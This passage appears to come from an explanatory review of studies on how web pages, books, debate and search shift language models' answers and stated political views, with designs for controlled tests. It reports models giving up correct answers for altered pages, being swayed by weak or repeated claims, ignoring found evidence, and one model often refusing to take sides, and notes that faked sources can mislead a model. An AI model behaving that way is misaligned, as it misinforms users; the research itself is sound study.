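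For the bus question, the simplest control is to ask again without a search. Some answers will change by chance, and some models may respond to a repeated question as if their first answer had been wrong. If 12% of answers change after the model reads the search results and 5% change when the researcher repeats the question without a search, the results can account for roughly 7 percentage points at most.

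As another control, the researcher can give the model search results of the same length and format on an irrelevant topic, such as the history of lighthouses. If the model's view of free buses still changes, the cause is probably the long input or the search routine itself, because the pages contained no argument about buses.

When the pages give equally good evidence for both sides, a model that was very confident in one view might reasonably become less confident, but it should not end up firmly holding the opposite view. If it does, the order of the pages may be the cause, so the researcher should shuffle them between runs.

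The main test uses one-sided pages, which should come in four kinds: strong and weak evidence for free buses, and strong and weak evidence against them. The two-year trial would count as strong and the campaigner's column as weak. Graders have to rate the evidence before they see how the model responds. Otherwise they could too easily decide that any page that changed the model's view must have been weak. The strong and weak pages should also match in length and tone, so that polished writing isn't mistaken for good evidence.

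Testing models with both strong and weak pages helps separate good judgement from stubbornness. Suppose three models start at 30 on the agreement scale, opposed to free buses, and stay close to 30 in the controls. The first moves to 54 after the column and 56 after the trial. Its response to the column is capture, because the weak page moved it almost as far as the strong one. The second moves to 33 after the column and 56 after the trial, as a careful reader might. The third stays at 30 after both. A study that used only weak pages would rank the third model first, even though its view did not change after a good trial.

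The researcher should also run each version with the model's earlier answer visible and with it hidden. When the answer is visible, the model reads the pages in the same conversation in which it argued against free buses, so its earlier words can influence its new answer. To hide the answer, the researcher starts a new conversation with only the question and the pages. The researcher then compares the result with separate runs that had no search. A difference between the two arrangements shows how much the model's earlier text matters. Most audits of deployed chatbots can't show this, because they record only one answer to each question.

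The study would have seven versions of each question: the repeated question, irrelevant pages, balanced pages and four kinds of one-sided pages. Testing each with the prior answer visible and hidden makes 14. With 50 questions and 20 runs of each version, there would be 14,000 answers to analyse. Because the 20 runs all repeat the same question, the researcher should average them for each question before comparing versions. To test the point about copied sources, the study would also need three rewrites of one report and three independent reports, with the larger shift expected after the independent ones.

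In all of these versions the researcher chooses the pages, which isolates the effect of reading them but leaves out the step where Grok 4 went wrong, writing its own query. To include that step, the researcher would have to let the model search the live web, save every query it wrote and every page it opened, and then give the saved pages to a fresh copy of the model. If the fresh copy changes its view just as often, the pages are enough to explain the change, and the saved queries may show why the model found those pages.

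## How far does ordinary reading move a model's stated views?

In a November 2025 study, Geng and colleagues gave chat models ordinary political books and speeches that were not written to fool an AI system.

Each of six models first answered the 51 survey questions by choosing to support or oppose a policy. It then received one of the 14 texts, which the researchers cut off at 80,000 words. The model summarised the parts that best captured the spirit of the text and answered the questions again. The conservative texts included Machiavelli's *The Prince* and the policy programme *Mandate for Leadership 2025*, and the progressive ones included Marx's *Capital* and a 2010 speech by Bernie Sanders. In the research version, the model got only a title, searched the web for material with an open-source research agent, and summarised what it found.

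The table shows how often the models' answers changed, averaged over the 14 texts. The behaviour columns cover the tasks in which a model's choice implies a stance.

| Model | Reading: stated view | Reading: behaviour | Web research: stated view | Web research: behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 27.2% | 23.3% | 10.8% | 24.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 18.4% | 17.8% | 10.6% | 14.9% |
| GPT-5 | 13.5% | 10.1% | 1.7% | 9.9% |
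| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.0% | 25.6% | 9.5% | 23.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12.2% | 9.1% | 10.1% | 8.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 6.7% | 15.6% | 5.3% | 10.8% |

For Grok 4, 27.2% is about 14 of the 51 questions, but the number varied widely by text. Grok 4 changed sides on 26 questions after *Mandate for Leadership*, 26 after Roger Scruton's *Conservatism*, and only seven after Simone de Beauvoir's *The Second Sex*. GPT-5 changed one answer after John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice*.

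Some of these averages don't match the paper's own detailed results. GPT-5's stated-view figures for the 14 texts average 10.4%, not 13.5%, and Grok 4's behaviour figures average 32.5%, not 23.3%. Geng and colleagues don't explain the differences, so the table is only a rough guide.

### Would the answers have changed anyway?

Geng and colleagues describe no control run in which a model answered the questions again without reading anything. They did test whether the share of changed answers was greater than zero. In AIhub's *The malleable mind* (2026), a summary of the study, first author Jiayi Geng cites the low p-values as a sign that the shifts are systematic and not noise. But the test can't rule out noise, because the share of changed answers is never negative. A model that changed a few answers at random after every text would also pass.

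In the paper, GPT-5 gave exactly the same 51 answers before and after researching five of the 14 titles on the web. That would be very unlikely if it often picked its answers at random.

The models' ratings on the 0-to-100 agreement scale are the best evidence that reading had an effect. The next table averages the paper's results for the seven conservative and seven progressive texts. A positive shift means the model moved away from the side it started on.

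| Model | Conservative texts: answers changed | Conservative texts: average shift | Progressive texts: answers changed | Progressive texts: average shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 34% | +37 | 20% | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 27% | +14 | 9% | +2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 15% | +6 | 11% | +2 |
| GPT-5 | 15% | +6 | 6% | −1 |

Grok 4's ratings moved by 37 points on average after the conservative texts and hardly at all after the progressive ones. The procedure was the same in both cases, so repeating the questions can't explain the difference. Geng and colleagues point out that the models mostly started on the progressive side, which left more room to move in the conservative direction. GPT-5, for instance, gave conservative answers to about 22% of the questions before it read anything.

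The support-or-oppose answers look noisier. After reading *Capital*, Grok 4 changed sides on 14 questions, but its average rating did not change. After reading the conservative texts, Claude Sonnet 4 changed 27% of its answers, but its share of conservative answers rose by only 4.5 percentage points, so many of the changes must have gone the other way. The headline percentages therefore probably reflect both a real effect of the conservative texts and a fair amount of chance.

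The behaviour figures warrant even more caution. Gemini 2.5 Pro changed between 23% and 33% of its choices after every text it read, whatever the text's politics, and between 18% and 32% after web research. The same pattern would appear if about a quarter of its choices varied from run to run. Some tasks are also poor indicators of political views. In one, a model working at a border checkpoint turned away a traveller with missing documents, and the grading model counted this as support for stricter immigration controls. The evidence for Grok 4 is more convincing because the model changed 48% of its choices after conservative texts and 17% after progressive ones.

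It is hard to say how much of the movement was justified, because Geng and colleagues did not grade the evidence in the texts. But Russell Kirk's *The Conservative Mind*, a 1950s history of ideas, can't contain evidence on some of the survey questions, such as whether to ban TikTok, and Grok 4's ratings still moved by 55 points on average after the model read it. Part of this may be imitation, because the model had just summarised the spirit of the book and may have kept answering in that spirit.

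All six models date from 2025, and Geng's March 2026 summary adds no newer ones, so the percentages may not hold for the models people use now.

### Whole books and short excerpts

Geng and colleagues tested whether length mattered by giving four models 5,000, 20,000 or 80,000 tokens from each of four texts. With the two conservative texts, more reading generally meant more changed answers. With the two progressive texts, answers usually changed early or not at all. The researchers had chosen texts that already produced visible changes, so a typical book would probably show a weaker pattern. A single web search can fall near the low end of this range; Anthropic's Shannon example used about 6,000 tokens.

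All six models changed fewer stated views after web research than after reading. Geng and colleagues think this is because research agents often don't load whole web pages, since model providers restrict this for copyright reasons. The agents collect short excerpts and write short summaries instead, even though they were prompted for complete sources in this study. No experiment tested this explanation directly. Another possible reason is that a search for a book's title brings up encyclopedia entries and critical reviews, which describe the book's argument without arguing for it.

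The research figures are probably closer than the reading figures to what happens when someone uses a chatbot with search switched on. The research figures could still be too low for a question like the one about free buses, because the model would search for that disputed question and find pages that argue about it. Geng and colleagues' models instead looked up a book and then answered questions on topics from rent control to the death penalty.

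### Which sentences matter?

Geng and colleagues also checked whether particular sentences caused the shifts. For each survey question, they used an embedding model to rank the sentences in a text by how close their meaning was to the question. An embedding model turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and sentences with similar meanings get similar numbers. They then replaced the closest 10, 50, 100 or 200 sentences with a placeholder and repeated the test. In a reverse version, the model being tested read only those sentences.

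After reading three conservative texts in full, Grok 4 changed 90% of its answers. With the relevant sentences masked, it changed between 83% and 90%. DeepSeek-V3.1 changed 17% after the full texts and between 7% and 17% with masking. Geng and colleagues conclude that the overall framing of a text moves the models more than the specific information it gives about a topic.

That is a broad conclusion for a test of two models, six texts and ten questions, in which each percentage for the conservative texts is based on 30 answers. The ten questions can't have been typical, because no text in the main experiment changed more than 51% of Grok 4's answers. Masking 200 sentences in a long book also leaves most of its argument in place.

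In the reverse test, Grok 4 read only relevant sentences from the conservative texts. Ten sentences changed 77% of its answers, and fifty changed 90%, as many as the whole text did. Ten relevant sentences were therefore nearly enough to produce the full shift, even though the shift also persisted without them. That many sentences could easily fit into a handful of search snippets.

Cisneros-Velarde (2026), in *Can One-sided Arguments Lead to Response Change in Large Language Models?*, used even shorter texts, with each argument a single plain sentence. The study covered 30 controversial questions on history, politics and religion, each with three to seven arguments for the same side. Five open models answered each question 50 times, and Cisneros-Velarde used each model's majority answer. Llama 3.3 70B's answer matched the side argued for on 10% of the yes-or-no questions before it was given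 the arguments and on 43% afterwards.

Cisneros-Velarde then swapped in arguments from a different question, a control much like the irrelevant pages in the previous section. Llama 3.3 70B's figure fell from 43% to 7% when the arguments came as plain text, so their content mattered. But for two smaller models, Mistral 7B and Gemma 3 4B, arguments from another question in the same subject area worked just as well as the right ones in several settings. These models may have been partly going along with whatever list came before the question.

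The study also compared presenting the arguments as a plain paragraph with presenting them as a dialogue in which the model had supposedly already agreed with each one. When the model had to answer "I agree" or "I disagree", the dialogue had the stronger effect in seven of ten comparisons. For example, GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 3% of questions without arguments, 40% after the paragraph and 57% after the dialogue. But with direct yes-or-no questions, the paragraph had a much stronger effect on the same model than the dialogue did (60% against 17%).

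The dialogue roughly approximates a longer chat, where a model's earlier endorsement of a page stays in its context window. In the experiment, though, the earlier agreement was invented, and even then most answers that started out negative or neutral stayed that way.

### Arguments for both sides

*Comparing the Subjective Opinions and Justifications of LLMs and Web Search Engines* (Chowdhury, Hristidis and colleagues, 2026) collected up to 100 results each from Google and Bing for 544 opinion questions. The web pages showed a wider range of stances than the answers of small ChatGPT and Gemini models, which mostly resembled each other. A model that searches the web on a contested question will therefore often read pages that disagree with its prior answer, along with others that support it.

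In *MILLSTONE*, Triedman and Shmatikov (2025) deliberately varied this balance. They took 107 debates from Encyclopaedia Britannica's ProCon website, with about a thousand arguments written by people for human readers. The models saw no arguments, arguments for one side only, three arguments for one side and one for the other, or equal numbers for each side. They used six neutral wordings of every question, shuffled the arguments, and ran each version 15 times. They also ran the questions many times without arguments, so they could measure how much the answers varied anyway, which Geng and colleagues could not. Five models answered all 107 questions, and four more answered the ten on which those five disagreed most.

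The models often started with firm views. In 39% of model-issue pairs, the model took the same side in at least 95% of its answers when shown no arguments. Even so, the models generally moved toward the arguments they read. Without arguments, Claude 3.5 Haiku was evenly split on whether to take down historic statues. It supported removal every time when it saw only arguments for it, and opposed removal 97% of the time when it saw only arguments against.

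One dissenting argument could undo much of this. When Llama 3.1 405B read only criticism of the Affordable Care Act, the US health insurance law, it sided with the critics in every answer. When one argument in favour was added, it sided with them in only 6.7% of answers. For eight of the nine models, a lone argument moved answers by more than 50 percentage points on at least one issue. A careful reader might give a lone argument that much weight if it were much better than the rest, but Triedman and Shmatikov did not grade the arguments for quality. In the healthcare case, the model may have already leaned towards supporting the law and needed only one argument in favour to return to that view.

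Triedman and Shmatikov sum up each model's responses in an "open-mindedness" score from 0 to 100. For each issue it is

$$\text{score} = \frac{100}{9} \sum_{c} w_c \, |p_c - p_0|$$

where $p_0$ is the share of answers in favour without arguments, $p_c$ is the share with a given mix of arguments, and the sum includes only the mixes that flip the model's most common answer. The weight $w_c$ is 1 for one-sided arguments, 2 for three against one, and 3 for a balanced set. If a model goes from 67% in favour to 14% after reading three arguments against and one for, that adds 2 × 0.53 = 1.06 to the sum.

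On the ten contested issues, Grok 3 scored highest, at 10.58 (39% above the median), and Grok 3 mini scored lowest, at 5.67. Triedman and Shmatikov don't claim that a higher score is better. They are right not to, because the score gives the most weight to flips after balanced arguments, and equal numbers of arguments for each side usually give a model little reason to change sides. A high score can therefore come from instability as well as from sensible openness.

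Unlike the other models, Claude Opus 4 often refused to take a side. With no arguments in its context window, it refused 83% of the time on gun control, 74% on reparations for slavery and 38% on legal abortion. When it was given arguments, even balanced ones, it almost never refused, though a balanced set of arguments gives a model little reason to start taking sides. The prompt pressed the models to choose between two positions, however, so a user who asks a more open question may still get a neutral answer.

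Arguments also sometimes backfired, though this was uncommon for most of the models. When Llama 3.1 8B read only arguments against a ban on TikTok, its support for the ban rose by 12 percentage points.

### When the user argues back

The user's own messages can also move a model. In *Beyond One-Way Influence*, a study for the 2026 CHI conference on human-computer interaction, Jiang, Guo and colleagues assigned each of 266 people in the US one of 50 controversial topics. About a third read a statement against their own view. The others debated GPT-4o, which the researchers had told to oppose them, for at least ten minutes.

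On a five-point scale, people's opinions changed by an average of 0.87 points after the debate, compared with 0.75 for those who only read the statement, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4o's position changed by 1.19 points, usually towards neutral and not all the way to the user's side. When it also had personal information about the user, such as their age, job and written opinion on the topic, its position changed by 1.48 points. Both people and GPT-4o were most likely to change their stance in exchanges where people told personal stories.

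However, the researchers assigned GPT-4o's opening position in the prompt, so the results show how firmly it kept to an instruction to disagree, not how firmly it kept to its own view. It may have given up an assigned position more easily than one of its own, especially if the assigned position conflicted with what it would otherwise have said.

Geng and colleagues avoided this problem in another part of their study. They found moral dilemmas and safety-related requests on which two models already disagreed, and had the models debate for ten rounds. GPT-5 changed its stated position in 54.7% of cases, and in 72.7% when the other model tried to persuade it with facts and data. The corresponding figures for Claude Sonnet 4 were 24.9% and 27.2%. GPT-5 was therefore much less steady than Claude in debate, although it had been the steadier of the two when reading a book. The researchers say Claude's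 tendency to refuse risky requests may explain part of the gap, because a refusal is hard to argue with and can even persuade the other model that the request is harmful.

A model that never adapted to its user might not be an improvement. Myakala and colleagues tested how well seven older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, track a user's changing beliefs. They used 2,400 conversation histories of 10 to 50 sessions each, more than half of them synthetic. The models that adapted most to the user were poor at resisting drift, while those that kept closer to the facts missed real changes in the user's beliefs. These results concern how models track the user's beliefs, so they are weak evidence about a model's own stance, but they show the same tension between being steady and being responsive.

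### Questions that have no answer

*Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (Xie, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) tested whether search makes a model less willing to say that nobody knows the answer when that is the right view. Half of its 1,188 questions were answerable. The other half asked about something unknown ("Who won the 2030 World Cup in football?"), contained a false assumption ("How many eggs do tigers lay?") or were too vague to answer. The researchers gave every question to nine models with and without search, and most of the searches used a copy of Wikipedia.

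Search raised the share of correct answers to answerable questions from 55.5% to 68.8%. On unanswerable questions, the share of responses that rightly declined to answer fell from 54.7% to 47.7%. Most of that fall came from a single small model, Hermes3-3B, which dropped from 60.8% to 27.5%. The other eight fell by about 2.5 percentage points on average, though one of them, Kimi-K2, improved slightly. For most models, the harm was small compared with the gain in accuracy.

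A search might have this effect because people seldom publish a page to say that something is unknown. Xie and colleagues found that only 13% to 22% of the documents retrieved for unanswerable questions contained any sign that the question had no answer. Six models correctly declined to answer about 90% of the time or more when all the retrieved documents contained such signs, but less than 20% of the time when all the documents seemed to support some answer. The researchers sorted these cases afterward instead of choosing the documents, so part of the gap may exist because some questions are more obviously unanswerable than others.

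When Xie and colleagues let OpenAI's o4-mini search up to 19 times, its accuracy on answerable questions levelled off after about seven searches, but the model declined unanswerable ones steadily less often as it searched more.

They also tested conversations of up to nine turns, though only with GPT-4o-mini. When some or all of the earlier questions were answerable, the model became less likely to decline an unanswerable question at the end. When none were, it declined about as often as before or slightly more often. The harm over several turns may therefore come less from the accumulated pages than from the model having found answers to earlier questions.

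## What decides whether the model keeps its answer or adopts the page's?

Grok 4 changed its political answers far more than GPT-5 did after reading the same books. It is hard to say which model responded better, because political questions have no agreed answers. Responses are easier to judge when the question has a known answer. A researcher can then test whether a model resists a page with the wrong answer and learns from a page with the right one.

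### How confident the model was

In *ClashEval* (2024), Wu, Wu and Zou gave six models excerpts with correct answers and excerpts with altered ones. They had GPT-4o write 1,294 questions from drug reference pages, news reports, Olympic records and Wikipedia articles, and kept the excerpt that contained each answer. Then they altered the answers in the excerpts. They changed maximum drug doses to between a tenth and ten times the true value, and moved years by up to a century. For a name like Bob Green, the changes ranged from "Rob Greene" to "Blob Lawnface". Each model answered every question with and without an excerpt.

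| Model | Only the model was right: kept its answer | Only the model was right: adopted the page's | Only the page was right: adopted the page's | Only the page was right: kept its answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 59% | 31% | 90% | 4% |
| Claude Sonnet | 44% | 40% | 88% | 5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 39% | 49% | 86% | 7% |
| GPT-4o | 33% | 61% | 90% | 4% |
| GPT-3.5 | 24% | 63% | 84% | 6% |
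| Llama-3 | 21% | 53% | 79% | 4% |

The remaining answers matched neither the model's first answer nor the page. All six models gave up correct answers (31% to 63% of cases) far more often than they kept wrong ones (4% to 7%). Claude Opus adopted wrong answers about half as often as GPT-4o and accepted corrections just as often, so a model can resist bad pages better without rejecting more corrections.

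Wu and colleagues estimated a model's confidence from the probability it gave to the words of its first answer. Models adopted the page's answer somewhat less often when their confidence was higher. For every 10-point rise in confidence, the adoption rate fell by between 1 and 4.5 percentage points, depending on the subject. If that trend holds over the whole range, the rate would be at most 45 points lower at complete confidence than at zero confidence.

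Models also followed a page less often the further its answer was from their own. This is reasonable, since it takes more evidence to justify a tenfold overdose than a slightly unusual dose. The headline rates therefore depend on the mix of errors. If Wu and colleagues had used only subtle errors, the models would probably have followed the pages more often.

All six models are now old, and the test usually supplied one short excerpt that directly answered the question. When the researchers gave GPT-4o and Claude Opus four extra documents, both became less accurate overall but less likely to adopt the wrong answer.

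Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, measured the role of confidence more precisely. They asked models which of two latitudes was correct for a city. They then told the model that another language model, with a stated accuracy between 50% and 100%, had picked the same option or the other one. The adviser was fictional. Advice like this is much simpler than a web page, but it has the advantage that Bayes' rule gives an exact correct response. If the model's confidence in its answer is $c$ and an adviser with accuracy $a$ disagrees, its confidence should become

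$$\frac{c\,(1-a)}{c\,(1-a) + (1-c)\,a}$$

If a model is 80% confident and an adviser that is right 70% of the time disagrees, Bayes' rule says the model's confidence should drop to about 63%, so it should keep its answer. Gemma 3 12B, a small open model from Google and the main one in the study, overreacted to opposing advice. When its first answer was hidden, its confidence moved 2.6 times as far as it should have after opposing advice, on average, but only 1.1 times as far after supporting advice. In the example, a drop 2.6 times as large would take the model from 80% to about 36%, and it would switch answers.

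Gemma's switching also had a sharp threshold. When the adviser disagreed, Gemma switched more often than not if its confidence was below a certain level, and mostly kept its answer if its confidence was above it. The threshold was 77% for an adviser with 50% accuracy, 92% for one with 60% and 96% for one with 70%. An ideal reasoner would switch only if its confidence were lower than the adviser's accuracy. The 50% case is the most striking because, on a two-option question, that adviser's answers are no better than guesses and give no reason to switch.

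### Whether the model can see its earlier answer

In those threshold trials, Kumaran and colleagues had replaced Gemma's first answer with "xx". When they left the answer visible, Gemma switched after opposing advice 39% of the time, compared with 85% when it was hidden. Averaged over opposing, supporting and absent advice, Gemma switched 13.1% of the time with the answer visible and 32.5% with it hidden. GPT-4o and OpenAI's o1-preview also switched less when they could see their answers.

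In a separate test, the researchers asked Gemma which of two numbers was even and sometimes displayed the wrong choice as its own first answer. Gemma corrected the false answer in 74.5% of trials but changed its real, correct answer in only 8.8%, so it was not simply copying the earlier text. When the researchers attributed the visible answer to another language model, seeing it no longer made Gemma less likely to switch. Gemma switched in 33.2% of those trials, compared with 31.3% when the answer was hidden.

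This steadiness is a bias, because seeing its answer again gives the model no new evidence that the answer is right. Gemma became more confident when it could see its answer, even without any advice. After opposing advice, the bias happened to offset much of Gemma's overreaction to that advice. Its confidence in its first answer was on average 30 points too low when the answer was hidden and about 9 points too high when it was visible.

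If the same holds for web pages, a chat model that has written out its argument against free buses should be harder to sway than one that searches before it says anything. But the bias would make a bad answer just as hard to change. If a weak opinion column changes the model's answer on the second turn, the new answer will appear as the model's own on the third, which may make a later correction harder.

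### Features of the page

Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024), in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, set the model's own view aside and tested how it chose between conflicting pages. They collected 238 contentious questions, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer, and used Google to find web pages on each side. They took one relevant passage from each page, showed a model one "yes" passage and one "no" passage, and told it to answer using only that text. A passage's *win rate* is the share of such contests in which the model's answer agreed with it:

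$$\text{win rate} = \frac{\text{contests in which the model took the passage's side}}{\text{all contests for that passage}}$$

For example, pairing a passage with six opposing passages, in both possible orders, gives 12 contests. If the model's answer agrees with the passage in nine of them, the passage's win rate is 75%.

A passage's relevance to the question predicted its win rate for every model except GPT-4. Reading difficulty and variety of vocabulary did not predict win rate. The researchers then edited passages and measured how the win rate changed, using an edit that added "Thanks for reading!" as a control. Adding an opening sentence that named the question raised a passage's win rate substantially, although the sentence contained no evidence. Adding scientific references or making the tone more objective had little effect or made the passage less convincing.

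Wan and colleagues see this as a mismatch with human judgement, since people give weight to references and tone. But in this experiment another language model made the edits. A reference added that way is not evidence that the passage is right, so ignoring it is not clearly a mistake. Favouring a page because it repeats the question is harder to defend. However, some of the "relevance" edits also made the passage's position more obvious, and that may be part of why the model favoured it.

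The models in that study could not see who had published a passage. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, supplied this information and little else. They wrote pairs of tables about fictional people, places and products that differed in one fact, such as a person's date of birth. They attributed each table to an invented government agency, newspaper, private individual or social media user. Thirteen open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, then chose between the two facts. The researchers measured a source's influence by how much its name changed the probability of an answer:

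$$\text{source preference} = P(\text{answer} \mid \text{sources named}) - P(\text{answer} \mid \text{no sources named})$$

Every model preferred a fact with a named source to one without. Overall, the models ranked governments above newspapers, and newspapers above individuals and social media users. Eleven of the 13 models ranked both kinds of institution above both kinds of individual. Models also favoured newspapers with larger circulations and accounts with more followers. A person's age, gender or academic title made only a small difference.

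But when a claim from a less credible source appeared more than once, models could come to prefer it to the claim from a more credible source. The reader in the press-release example makes the same mistake by counting one source three times. Schuster and colleagues reduced the effect with further training. Someone who wants to mislead a model can fake both a respectable source and many sources that agree.

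Because the facts were fictional, the models had no prior answers. The results therefore show which page a model follows when pages disagree, and only indirectly whether that page could override the model's own view. The models also rarely declined to choose, even when two equally plausible tables had no named sources and so gave no reason to pick either. When Schuster and colleagues added the option "Can't be answered" in this case, most models gave it less than half the probability, and the three OLMo-2 models, from the Allen Institute for AI, gave it 1% or less.

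A model's statements about which evidence it trusts don't reliably predict its choices. Wan and colleagues found little relation between the passages a model rated as convincing and those whose answers it adopted. Schuster and colleagues compared what models said when asked directly about the credibility of sources with how they behaved, across 195 combinations of model and source type. In 139, the stated preference was in the same direction as the model's behaviour but stronger. In 38, it was the opposite of a significant preference the model had shown in practice.

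The order of the pages can matter too, because models can favour an option for its position. Both studies therefore ran every pair in both orders. Schuster and colleagues found that models with a stronger position bias tended to show weaker source preferences, perhaps because position determined some of their choices regardless of source.

### Conflicting and unhelpful results

Most searches return more than two passages, and sometimes none of them helps. In *SealQA*, Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) wrote 254 factual questions for which a search tends to return either a mix of right and wrong answers or no right answer. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, answered 22.4% correctly without search and 11.0% with Google results in its prompt.

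Search lowered DeepSeek-R1's score on questions it could often answer from training. On facts that never change, its score fell from 32.9% to 15.2%. On facts that usually change within a year, it rose slightly, from 6.2% to 7.8%. Pham and colleagues write that unhelpful results do more harm than conflicting ones, but DeepSeek-R1 lost almost as much with either, at 11.8 and 11.1 percentage points. Having the right answer somewhere among the conflicting results hardly helped it.

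GPT-5's score, by contrast, rose from 37.8% to 63.8% with search, though the researchers acknowledge that it may have found the published dataset online. It could also write its own queries in ChatGPT's search tool, while DeepSeek-R1 received a fixed set of results. GPT-4.1 allows a fairer comparison because it was tested with both methods, and its results show that whether search helps can depend on how the model searches. It scored 15.0% without search, 14.6% with results placed in its prompt and 20.5% with ChatGPT's search.

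The researchers suggest that longer reasoning over noisy results can amplify misleading information, but their evidence is thin. On the 111 hardest questions, OpenAI's o4-mini scored 6.3% at low reasoning effort and 4.5% at high effort, a difference of two questions. o3 did slightly better at high effort.

In another version of the test, Pham and colleagues hid one useful document among irrelevant or misleading ones. Its position made little consistent difference, unlike in the tests with two competing passages, but the number of other documents mattered. With the useful document first, GPT-4o mini's accuracy fell from 24.0% with 12 other documents to 3.9% with 30, while the newer GPT-4.1 mini's fell only from 32.7% to 29.5%. Distraction can't explain all the failures, because GPT-4.1 answered only 48% of the questions correctly when it received nothing but useful documents.

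### Reasoning before the search

Models can yield too easily to a page, but they can also find the right page and fail to use it. *Knowledge Integration Decay in Search-Augmented Reasoning of Large Language Models* (Yu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tests whether this failure is more common when a model has already reasoned at length.

Yu and colleagues used questions that require facts from several documents, such as which of two films has the older director. Three open reasoning models (two versions of Qwen3, and QwQ-32B) reasoned, searched once and then answered. The researchers varied how much the models reasoned before searching, and all three did worse as that reasoning got longer. Poor search can't explain this decline, which the researchers call *knowledge integration decay*, because they made sure the results always contained every document needed.

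Their explanation involves *attention*, the weights that determine how much a model draws on each earlier token as it processes a new one. For each token $i$ in the retrieved documents $d$, they compared the attention going to the earlier reasoning with the attention staying inside the documents:

$$\text{interference} = \frac{1}{|d|} \sum_{i \in d} \log \frac{\text{attention from } i \text{ to the earlier reasoning}}{\text{attention from } i \text{ to the documents}}$$

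In the smaller Qwen3 model, this number rose sharply with the length of the reasoning. Yu and colleagues conclude that the old reasoning distorts how the model processes the new documents. But the formula itself would produce some of this rise. If a model spread its attention evenly over all tokens, doubling the length of the reasoning would double the top of the fraction and raise the score by log 2, or about 0.69, even though the model gave its own words no extra weight.

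The better evidence comes from moving the documents. The researchers kept the usual copy after the model's reasoning and added another before it, where the reasoning could not affect how the model processed that copy. On two-step questions from another test set, this raised the larger Qwen3 model's score for word overlap with the correct answer from 25.3 to 35.2. Placing both copies after the reasoning gave only 26.6, so repetition alone does not explain the gain. A single copy at the start gave 31.4.

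Reasoning before a search can help or hurt a model's score. On one group of questions that involved comparing facts from several documents, the larger Qwen3 model scored 67.3 when it received documents at the start and 39.4 when it searched while reasoning. QwQ-32B scored higher when it searched while reasoning, with 77.0 against 68.9 when it received documents at the start. A model often needs to reason first to work out what to look up.

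These scores don't show that the models kept an earlier answer, because a model that fails to combine two documents may produce a new wrong answer instead. Yu and colleagues show that useful text can lose its influence after long reasoning, which would make a model more likely to keep an answer it had already reached.

### Searching for the model's own guesses

A model can also make contrary evidence less likely to turn up by searching for what it already suspects. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) examines this in *search agents*, models that run many searches in a row to answer a hard question. It describes a problem it calls *intrinsic knowledge dependence*, in which the agent guesses an answer from its training and uses the web mainly to confirm it.

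The researchers traced where the key information in each query first appeared. For every model they analysed, more than half of the queries drew it from the model's own reasoning, not from a page it had retrieved, and the share passed 60% later in the search. When a search did return a document supporting the correct answer, the models used that evidence less than a third of the time, from 24.7% for GLM-5.1 to 32.2% for DeepSeek v3.2. The researchers counted evidence as used if it appeared in the model's reasoning or final answer within the next three rounds.

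Starting from a guess is not a fault in itself, since a person solving a puzzle with many clues also thinks of a candidate and checks it. Knowing that a query came from a guess doesn't show whether the agent would accept a page that disproved it. The low use of supporting evidence is more worrying, although the measure would count a document as ignored even if the agent returned to it after four rounds.

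Another experiment tested six open models on BrowseComp-Plus, a set of hard questions with a fixed library of documents. Without search, the models answered an average of 26.1% of the questions correctly in at least one of four attempts. When search was turned on but every document supporting the correct answer was removed, the average fell to 6.2%. MiniMax M2.5 dropped from 44.5% to 8.0%.

An agent that stuck to its first guess would have kept most of those correct answers, but failing to find support seems to have made these agents abandon them. They may have been applying a crude version of a sensible rule, since a thorough search that finds nothing is some evidence against a guess. But the researchers had removed the evidence, and the agents had no way to know that. The scores count only correct answers, so they don't show how often an agent adopted a wrong answer from the remaining pages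 or how often it finished without an answer.

The researchers wrote 335 new questions that depended on obscure facts from the previous 90 days, so that they could test search without help from memory. None of the 11 models tested, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored above 2% without search. With search, they scored between 28.0% and 43.2%, which was 14 to 36 points lower than on the older BrowseComp questions. The two sets were about equally hard for people, who solved 31% of the new questions and 30% of the old ones, so some of the models' success on BrowseComp probably came from what they already knew. The new questions can't test whether a model keeps its own belief when a page contradicts it, because the models had almost no beliefs about these topics.

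### When models yield and when they cling

These results need not conflict, because a model can fail to use a page's evidence and still abandon its own answer. In *LiveBrowseComp*, the same kind of agent ignored most of the useful evidence it found and also lost correct answers it already had.

A model is most likely to adopt a page's answer when a single page directly states a plausible one and the model is not confident in its own, especially if its own answer is not written in the context window. It is also more likely to do so when the page explicitly addresses the question, names a reputable source or appears to be supported by other sources. *ClashEval* combined several of these conditions, which helps explain why the models it tested so often abandoned correct answers.

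A model is more likely to keep its answer when its confidence is very high, when the page's claim is absurd, or when it can see that it gave the answer itself. Long reasoning and evidence scattered over several documents can also keep the model from absorbing the page well enough to change its answer. A search built around the model's own guess may not return the contrary page, but the model may still drop the guess if the search finds no support for it.

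Some of these responses are sensible. A model should be more likely to keep an answer when it has good reason to be confident in it, and it should require more evidence before accepting an extreme claim. But restating the question in a page's first line, repeating a claim, or displaying the model's old answer can also change the result, even though none of these adds evidence.

The bus question shows how this could go wrong. A campaigner's column headed "Should your town make its buses free?" answers the user's question in its first sentence, and other sites may repeat it. The two-year trial might be described in a council report whose main finding is clear only after comparing two tables. The column has most of the features that lead a model to adopt a page's answer, while the report requires the model to combine information carefully, which long reasoning seems to make harder. The model's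 visible argument against free fares might help it resist the column, but could also make it too slow to accept the trial's findings.

That prediction goes beyond the experiments. Kumaran and colleagues used one-line advice about latitudes, and Yu and colleagues used factual questions that weren't in dispute. A researcher could check it by running the controlled test with strong and weak pages while varying how long the model reasons before it searches. The combined effect could differ from each factor's effect alone, just as Gemma's tendency to give criticism too much weight and its tendency to keep its own answer partly cancelled out.

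## Why does a model repeat a page instead of reasoning about it?

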